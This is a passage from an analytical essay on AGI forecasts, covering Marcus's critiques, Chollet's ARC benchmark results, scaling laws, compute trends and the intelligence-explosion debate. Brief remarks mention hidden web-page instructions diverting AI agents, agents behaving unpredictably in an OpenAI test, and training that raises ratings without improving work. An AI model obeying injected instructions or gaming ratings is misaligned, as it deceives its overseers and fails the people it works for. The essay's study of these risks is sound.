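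Another two concern transfer to new situations. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A widely shared video claimed that DeepMind's program had realised that the best technique was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the program had no concept of a tunnel or a wall, and had only learned what to do in particular scenarios. He also expected deep learning to work less well in politics or economics, which keep changing, than in Go, whose rules stay the same.

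Three limits concern missing structure. First, most language models of the time treated a sentence as a string of words, although clauses nest inside other clauses. Second, they therefore had trouble telling "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", and making inferences that depend on the difference. Third, the networks learned correlations without causes. For example, children know more words as they get taller, but their height does not cause them to learn words.

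The last three concern trust. Networks had mistaken lightly defaced stop signs for speed-limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Engineers could not guarantee that a network that worked in one setting would work in another, and nobody could easily tell why a network gave a particular output. A later section discusses this last problem.

Marcus traced many of these failures to a weakness he had demonstrated in 1997 in small networks, which could fill in gaps between their training examples but could not extend a rule beyond them. He trained the networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 (1111 in binary) into 14 (1110), for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never required the networks to produce a 1 in the last place.

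He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. He gave no date for AGI, and nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far". The list was a largely accurate description of the systems of 2018, but it supports a distant date for AGI only if the missing abilities would take a long time to develop.

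### Three experiments

Marcus relied on three recent experiments, each of which changed a task in a way that would hardly trouble a person. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's first Atari method, on standard Breakout and then altered the game without letting A3C practise further. When they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points, while their own system, which learned explicit rules of cause and effect, averaged 41. When they put a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C scored about 10 and their system 35.

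The researchers who tested A3C worked for Vicarious, the company developing the rival system, and that system received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen. To make the comparison fairer, they gave a second version of A3C the same information, but it still scored only 11 with the raised paddle. They reported no score for A3C on the unaltered game, so their results don't show how much of its skill it lost. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a tiny fraction of the 38 days of play used to train each of DeepMind's original players.

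*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested models that answered questions by marking the answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. One paragraph stated that the quarterback John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked which quarterback had been 38 in that game, a model correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

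A program wrote most of these distracting sentences by changing the names, numbers and key words in a question and adding a false answer. Paid workers then corrected the grammar. The average score of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. People's scores also fell, from 93% to 80%, but mainly because the test counted the worst result from up to five sentences, which gave people several chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, people lost about 3 points, while the models lost about 29 on average. The models had evidently been choosing answers from sentences that resembled the question.

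The third experiment tested compositional skill, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, invented a language of 20,910 commands in which "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. They tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, then the standard tool for machine translation. When they picked the test commands at random, the best network got 99.8% right. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best network got 20.8% right. They also trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs both alone and in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

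This failure seems less strange given that nothing in training showed the network that jumping was the same kind of thing as walking. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this, and found that accuracy rose to 38% after eight examples of "jump" in combinations and to 88% after 32. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested new combinations of words that the networks had already seen in other combinations. Baroni's review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), reports that the networks still failed badly when they first had to put "around" and "right" together. On the other side, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) showed that careful tuning produced some generalisation.

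Together these experiments show that a network can score high on an ordinary test by using a shallow method. But in each case researchers had trained the network for one narrow task, so its failure is little evidence of how a network with much broader training would perform. Lake and Baroni themselves suggested ways that networks might gain the missing ability, including training on many small learning problems with similar rules.

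### Performance, competence and Chollet's puzzles

Brooks explained in MIT Technology Review why such results surprise people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she also knows how to pay for the bus. We see a performance, meaning success at one task, and infer a competence, meaning the wider understanding a person would need to succeed at it. This inference works well for people, but it failed for the captioning programs, as his Frisbee example showed.

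In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) turned this observation into a theory. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can take the skill as a sign of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers' knowledge or from millions of practice games. With enough of either, developers can give a system any level of skill without making it better at learning anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking account of what it already knew and how much it practised.

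His formal definition is long, but at its core is a ratio that he averages over many tasks:

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task that is equally difficult for both. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of practice and the other 50. The first is three times as intelligent by this measure, since it used 20 units in all and the other used 60.

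To measure this ability, Chollet published 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles require no language or learned facts, only ideas that people seem to have from birth, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them. Three people with high IQs solved every puzzle between them.

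Chollet wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no existing machine-learning technique could approach ARC. He expected a solution to come from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. He thought a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. But he called these claims highly speculative and compared them to the failed hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities.

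Two later papers support his caution. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Both objections weaken the conclusions that could be drawn from success on ARC, as well as those drawn from failure in 2019.

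### Common sense and new words

The common-sense questions were the first to be solved. Marcus had listed some that people answer without special training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer them with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that "entirely different sorts of tools are needed". Chatbots now routinely answer such questions, along with Brooks's questions about Frisbees.

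The main tool was text prediction, as in GPT-2, with much larger networks and further training on people's ratings. Marcus had written that no training set would tell us how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, or whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience. Networks trained on a large enough collection of human writing turned out to be able to answer such questions. This refutes the prediction that deep learning had little to offer on them, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot understands bicycles as a mechanic does.

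Larger models also learned to use definitions. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could use an invented word sensibly in a sentence after being given its definition, with no change to its weights. A current chatbot can do the same with "schmister" and tell you who has one. This learning within a conversation is very useful, but it is only part of what people do. A person may remember a new word for years, whereas the model has the definition only in the text it is reading and can't use it in the next conversation unless another program saves it.

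Networks needed more than size to gain compositional skill. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had trained a standard network on a long series of small artificial tasks, each with its own word meanings, much as they had proposed in 2017. The network passed the "jump" test almost perfectly but still failed when the answers were longer than those in training. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) still aimed to diagnose a "compositional gap" in transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

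### The ARC results

For five years, results on ARC largely supported Chollet's view that existing methods would fail. Chollet, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, said that the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The models became far larger and more useful over that period, but size alone did very little to raise their scores on these puzzles.

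On December 20, 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC's non-public puzzles within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, which the 2019 rules allowed. On the 400 public test puzzles, the cheaper setting scored 82.8% and cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. OpenAI did not disclose the price of the more expensive setting, but Willison multiplied the cheaper setting's cost by 172 to estimate it at over $1.1 million, or nearly $2,900 a puzzle.

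OpenAI's earlier models mostly began answering at once, while o3 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. Chollet speculated that it searched through many possible chains, guided by a network, and he described this as a form of program search in which the programs are written in ordinary language. If he was right, his 2019 forecast was half correct, because the solution involved search but did not require the special programming language he had thought critical to progress. He called the result a surprising and important step and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

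He also denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which a smart person would score over 95%. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Competition entries run under strict limits on computation, so this figure doesn't show what a large commercial model could do with more. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, no longer separate the best models, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes them as nearly saturated.

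ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's organisation ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 and 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when testers turned its extra reasoning off. That was 34 points higher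 than it scored with the most reasoning on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. The 99.9% is better evidence of what the whole system can do, and it is hard to call it cheating for a system to remember its own reasoning, since people do the same when they play games. With either score, Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games as it played, which A3C could not do in 2017. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

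The ratio in the 2019 definition, though, divides by prior knowledge as well as practice. Astra began with an enormous amount of both, so counting its actions leaves out most of the divisor. Chollet had written that systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize also cautions that the games are closed and fully predictable, unlike the real world, and that mastering them does not prove AGI.

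### What still fails

A user can teach a chatbot a rule with one example, but only after its developer has trained it on trillions of words. A child hears well under a billion, so Marcus was right that people learn from far less data. His concern matters most where little data exists, as with a new scientific instrument or a rare disease.

Models have become more reliable in the cases he listed, but engineers still cannot guarantee their reliability. The Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl example would not fool a current model, but instructions hidden in a web page can still divert an AI agent from its task, which is a more serious version of the same trick. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that OpenAI could not predict what its agents would do in a test it had designed. It is also unclear how firmly models grasp the rules they infer. In September 2026, *PotARCin* was still testing whether a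 model that solves an ARC puzzle can reuse the rule on closely related ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the argument, often made by sceptics, that a silly mistake proves a system is not really intelligent. They argue that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many goals in many environments, that no single scale can measure it, and that AI will combine superhuman skill with errors few people would make. People have blind spots too, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads. On this view, neither an obvious error nor a brilliant result on one kind of test settles whether a system has great ability elsewhere. Brooks's warning about performance and competence therefore still holds, but applies to failures as well as successes.

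### The weak premise

The limits that Marcus described were real, and his critics had no good reason to dismiss them. Models became better at common-sense questions and verbal definitions mostly because they grew larger and were trained on more text. This was not enough for the ARC puzzles, which required training in extended reasoning and, for the interactive games, better ways of keeping a record of that reasoning. Deep learning still needs vast amounts of training data and still lacks guarantees.

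The forecast of slow progress failed because the people who made it underrated methods they already knew about. One was LeCun's proposal to train networks on video by having them predict the next frame, without human labels. Marcus discussed it in 2018 and thought it useful, but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". About a year later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which applied the same idea to text. Marcus's doubt was reasonable when he wrote, since nobody had yet shown what prediction could achieve at that scale. But the forecast needed a reason to think such methods would fail, which is a much stronger claim than doubting that they would work.

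Marcus has not conceded the larger point. In 2025 he cited systems such as o3, which can write and run ordinary computer code, as support for combining networks with symbolic methods. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in September 2026 that he disputed that Astra was AGI. His case for symbolic methods has some support. ARC Prize observed that Astra represented the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them, which looks a good deal like symbol manipulation. But Astra developed that shorthand itself, whereas Marcus had expected engineers to build symbolic machinery in.

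Chollet changed his mind more openly. In February 2024, Willison quoted him describing language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that worked by memorising and interpolating. By January 2025, he accepted that a system able to pass ARC-AGI-1 had some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He added that passing showed little about how close the system was to human intelligence.

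Both men's remaining objections give little support to the original argument, because a system can be powerful without learning as efficiently as a child. A company can train a model on trillions of words once, then run as many copies as its computers allow. The danger that Russell described also does not require a reliable machine. An agent that plans well most of the time but fails in ways its makers cannot predict could be harder to control than one that never errs.

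## The argument from growing computation and scale

Some researchers thought that deep learning, given more computation and data, might keep improving until it reached general intelligence, without any new idea about how minds work. Paul Christiano, who studied AI safety, made a cautious case for this in November 2016. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour even though its builders had learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence.

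Christiano put the chance that people would build such a system at more than 10%. He argued that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think, and he knew of no convincing argument that they would stop short of such a system. He expected it to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, since he thought other methods would need new ideas to surpass people. A sceptic who believed AGI would probably require a breakthrough could accept all of this, because Christiano needed only a real possibility to persuade safety researchers to study existing methods.

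Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models did better than programs containing facts about words and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors.

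Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation. Building knowledge into a program helps at first, so researchers keep doing it, but it complicates the program and makes extra computation harder to use. He thought that search and learning methods could keep using more computation without limit.

Sutton's examples are real, but they all come from fields where it is easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Vision is also a less clear case than he suggests. He acknowledged that modern networks still use convolution, which makes a network treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, and Marcus pointed out that engineers build that property in. Sutton's lesson is also about which methods win eventually, which can take decades, so it helps little in predicting when advances will come.

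### Eighteen doublings

Sutton had in mind the steady fall in the cost of computation that people call Moore's law. In *AI and compute* (May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing far faster than that, having doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and risen more than 300,000-fold.

OpenAI measured training computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train, and AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 in 2017, roughly 320,000 times as much. A 300,000-fold rise is slightly more than 18 doublings, which take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. If computation had doubled every two years, the pace OpenAI gave for Moore's law, it would have risen only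 sevenfold.

Under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez explained that most of the growth in computation came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. They deliberately picked well-known systems that used a lot of computation for their time, and had only 15 of them. A larger sample later gave a doubling time of 5.7 months for the decade to 2022.

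They also listed important results that had needed very little computation, including the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and today's chatbots. The 2017 experiment that introduced it used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. Whether later progress came "without a new idea" depends partly on the starting date, because the transformer was a new idea after 2016 but a known method by 2018.

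OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth in computation would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

### When the money runs out

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the trend. He used OpenAI's first estimate of the doubling time, 3.5 months, at which computation grows about elevenfold a year. The price of computation was falling by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising slightly more slowly than computation, by a factor of ten every 1.05 to 1.28 years.

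Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 factors of ten, so a company could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.2 years. The United States government could spend $200 billion if it devoted 1% of GDP to a single experiment, as it had to the Manhattan Project at its peak, but this would extend the trend by little more than a year. (Carey's own estimates are slightly longer because one of his footnotes treats 0.97 years per factor of ten as 0.97 factors of ten per year, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) Even if specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper, he thought the trend could last about ten years at most.

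Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction.

Carey also asked what milestones the trend might reach before it stopped. By the median published estimate, simulating a human brain through 18 years of childhood would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and the trend would pass that within 3.5 years. But the estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, so the milestone is too uncertain to be much help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Using it that way also means assuming that somebody has found a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

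### Brooks's iPods

In 2017, Brooks had already warned against relying on such curves, a mistake he called "exponentialism". In MIT Technology Review, he recalled raising money for MIT's AI laboratory by showing sponsors how much storage an iPod had for $400 or less. It was 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. If it had doubled every year after that, a $400 iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256.

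Brooks explained that iPod storage stopped growing once the device could hold any reasonable person's music and videos. He was right that an exponential can end when it meets a physical limit or when nobody has an economic reason to continue it, and Carey's arithmetic applies the same reasoning to computation. But the iPod example doesn't show that any other exponential is about to end. To show that for computation, Brooks would have needed evidence that companies would soon have no use for more of it.

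Another objection was that extra effort was already achieving less. Marcus opened his 2018 paper by quoting Chollet, who had said the previous December that in the fields deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory". This was fair for image classification, where the best systems in the ImageNet competition had cut their error rate from about 15% in 2012 to just over 2% in 2017, leaving little to gain. Marcus took the remark as a sign that deep learning as a whole "may well be approaching a wall", which was a much larger claim. Progress on a test slows when systems have nearly mastered it, even if the method would still work well on harder problems.

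### From GPT to the scaling laws

Language was one of those harder problems. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of the company's earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the weights and training data.

GPT-2 set records on several tests without being trained for them. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program decides what a pronoun refers to, usually from two candidates. GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with the previous record of 63.7% and over 92% for people. In another test, which asks for the last word of a passage, it got 63.2%, compared with the previous record of 59.2% and over 95% for people. OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water and usually needed a few attempts to write something good.

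OpenAI guessed that more computation and data would bring further gains. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and the largest produced coherent text most easily. This was some evidence for the guess, but four models were too few to show how far the improvement would continue.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues tested the idea systematically in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many transformers, ranging in size from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. Their measure was the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of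 3.0, and one that always gave it 22% would have a loss of 1.5.

When neither data nor computation held a model back, its loss depended on the number of weights, N, as follows:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling model size, N, cuts the loss by about 5%, since the exponent is 0.076. The exponent for computation was 0.050 when the computation was divided optimally between model size and data. Each doubling of computation then cuts the loss by 3.4% and each tenfold increase cuts it by 11%, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. The relation between loss and computation held over eight orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must level off before the loss reaches zero.

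Both camps could see this result as support for their view. Returns diminish from the beginning, since each further improvement takes far more computation than the last. But they diminish predictably, and a company that can multiply its computation by ten every year can expect its loss to fall by about 11% every year.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most new computation to train larger models. With ten times the computation, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the advice was wrong and that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, but the general trend of improvement with scale still held.

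A model's loss can fall without the model gaining a particular ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and one wrong word can ruin a proof while barely changing the average. Abilities can also improve very unevenly as the loss falls. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of its attempts (0.8¹⁰), and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60%. Steady progress on the steps would look like a sudden jump on the task. The scaling laws don't indicate how low the loss must be before a model can do a particular job, or whether any loss would be low enough for general intelligence. Someone who believed in 2020 that scale would lead to AGI had good evidence that prediction would improve, but had to guess whether better prediction would produce general intelligence.

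### What happened to the trend

The growth that OpenAI described in 2018 did slow down. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reports that training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 2018 trend was roughly tenfold a year. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is about 3,100 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used. If Brockman had been right, the increase would have been around 100,000-fold by 2023.

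Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended before anyone reached the spending limits he described. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. Growth then resumed at a slower but still very fast rate. Epoch AI estimates that training computation among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so the end of the earlier trend did not mean the end of large increases.

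Carey's limits also proved too low, because he based them on 2017 budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the company would spend twice as much in a year as Carey thought any firm could spend on one experiment, although the total covers all its computing and not just one training run. Brooks's economic test explains why spending kept growing, since customers have kept finding uses for better models, whereas they had no use for a larger iPod.

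The same kind of limit now applies at a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold. The largest developers have outpaced chip production by taking a growing share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend much more closely on total production. Speeding up that production would require dramatic economic changes, since investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even so, Epoch AI thinks current trends appear set to continue through 2030.

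### Measuring what the models can do

Single tests are a poor way to follow progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original method, which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit the scores. A model's expected score is

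1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a were 0.2, a model five points better should score 73%. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that did.

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The points have no natural meaning, and Epoch AI calls a single value "an abstract number". A straight line on this scale does not show that the models are becoming more useful, or approaching general intelligence, at a constant rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two that led the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

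METR uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024.

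These figures are uncertain. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its tasks are also no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models precisely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Later evidence is too weak to show whether the 89-day doubling time lasted.

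A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which ordinary jobs often lack, so the horizon does not show that the model can take over two days of an employee's work.

Despite these problems, the horizons are the best evidence against what Brooks wrote in 2017. He criticised people who expected AI performance to rise by equal multiples at regular intervals. He was right that no law guaranteed such growth, but performance on METR's tasks did rise in roughly this way from 2019 to 2024, and then more quickly.

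### How much of this was scale

Developers now train a model in at least two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text, which is the kind of training Kaplan and colleagues studied. In a later stage, the model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first models of this type, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

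Since that month, the best score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year, while the trend for models without reasoning has been only 6 points a year. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) described the faster progress as "propped up by" reasoning models. The two rates appear to separate the effects of scale and reasoning, with scale contributing 6 points a year and reasoning the other 8.

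That division is too simple, because reasoning models start from large pre-trained ones, and the new training might have achieved little with a network the size of GPT-2. Developers also moved their best efforts to reasoning models after 2024, so the slower line may understate what larger models could have done without reasoning training. Most importantly, reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computation, as does a model that writes thousands of words before answering. Some of the gain from reasoning is therefore also a gain from scale. The index cannot show how much, because its method does not take computation into account.

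Developers have not resolved it either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without specifying how much each contributed.

The argument was wrong if it meant that developers only had to enlarge the text predictors of 2020, since even the great increase in size from GPT-3 to GPT-4o hardly helped with Chollet's ARC puzzles. Christiano's broader claim has held up well. Neural networks and reinforcement learning were both familiar in 2016, and he had expected reinforcement learning to be the way past human performance. Sutton's essay also fits the new training, in which a model tries many lines of reasoning and learns from the ones that work. But this training still depends on human knowledge, because the model first learns to reason by imitating an enormous quantity of human writing.

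Neither man's argument shows that the same approach will reach general intelligence. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly, as in programming, mathematics and games. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and people may still disagree about why. Developers can ask people or other models to rate such work, but ratings measure quality imperfectly, and more training can raise a model's ratings without improving its work.

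## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving AI. They bought the chips, designed the networks and chose the training. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good asked what would happen once machines could do that work. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

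The speed of improvement matters to the argument about danger because it affects how much warning people would get. If a system went from slightly better than its designers to far beyond them in a few weeks, people might never see the early, lesser failures that Garfinkel counted on, or might have no time to learn from them.

Good's conclusion assumes that general intelligence is something one machine can have more of than another, that machines can do AI research, and that the returns from that research do not shrink too fast. The third assumption does not follow from the other two. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages only a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The improvements continue forever, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore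 too strong, even if machines become excellent researchers.

### Whether "smarter" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected the first assumption in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

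Russell's reply shows that one species can dominate another without beating it at everything. But Kelly's premise is still a problem for Good's argument, because a machine might become excellent at programming while remaining poor at choosing which experiments to run, and its progress in AI research could then stall.

Intelligence is also hard to measure even when people agree about which systems are smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, uses chess ratings as an example. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI is improving "linearly" or "exponentially" means little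 without a unit of measurement.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

Chollet attacked Good's argument more broadly in his November 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage for MIRI, and the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak responded on their blogs.

Chollet argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes its body, surroundings and culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language and never learned to read. He also thought that if intelligence gave people great power, those with exceptionally high IQs would be solving the world's major problems, and they are not.

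Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs experience, but said this does not mean it needs a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the need for practice would hardly slow it down. He also thought that human geniuses are a poor guide to what machines could do, because all human brains are similar in size and almost identical in design. The smartest chimpanzees cannot build rockets, but that does not show that no human can. In *Quickies*, Aaronson replied to the claim about geniuses by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

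Boaz Barak accepted part of Chollet's point. He thought that people who change history usually have more than intelligence, citing William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who had a rather sad adult life. But he added that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. This is a better reply to Chollet than a list of geniuses, because Barak grants that intelligence is largely collective and points out that a machine civilisation could be collective too.

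Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, made an argument close to Chollet's. They distinguished a person's intelligence from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person, so they expected machines to take a long time to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. That is some reason to expect a gradual transition, but it is weaker evidence of how fast machines would improve once they had passed the best people.

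### No free lunch

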